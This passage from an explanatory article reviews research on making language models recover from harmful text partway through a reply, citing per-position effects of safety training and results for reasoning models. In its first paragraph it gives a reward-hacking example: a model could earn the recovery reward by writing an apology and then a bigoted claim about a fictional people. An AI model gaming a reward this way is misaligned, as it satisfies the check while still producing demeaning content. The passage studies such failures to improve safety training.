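With $\beta = 4.6$, a probability of 1% rises to 50%, but a probability of one in a million rises only to about one in 10,000. The method therefore works best where the model already has some tendency to recover. Young hasn't tested it in training. The choice of recovery tokens is a weak point, because a model could earn the reward by writing "Sorry, but people from Norland are thieves."

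Young also notes that stopping halfway is sometimes worse than finishing the reply and adding context. Stronger penalties at later positions push the model further from its original behavior, which could make it less fluent or less capable.

Other training methods can also affect later text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with a curriculum, which trains the model in planned stages. If these are natural logarithms, unsafe tokens typically became about 27 times less likely with the standard method and 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. The effect of standard safety training therefore weakens later in a reply but doesn't always vanish.

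*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason before they answer. After training on safety problems, their predictions differed from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer, but changed little on general questions. This measurement is harder to interpret because a model's wording can change without the model becoming safer. Young recommends the more direct check of measuring how often a model recovers after harmful text of different lengths.
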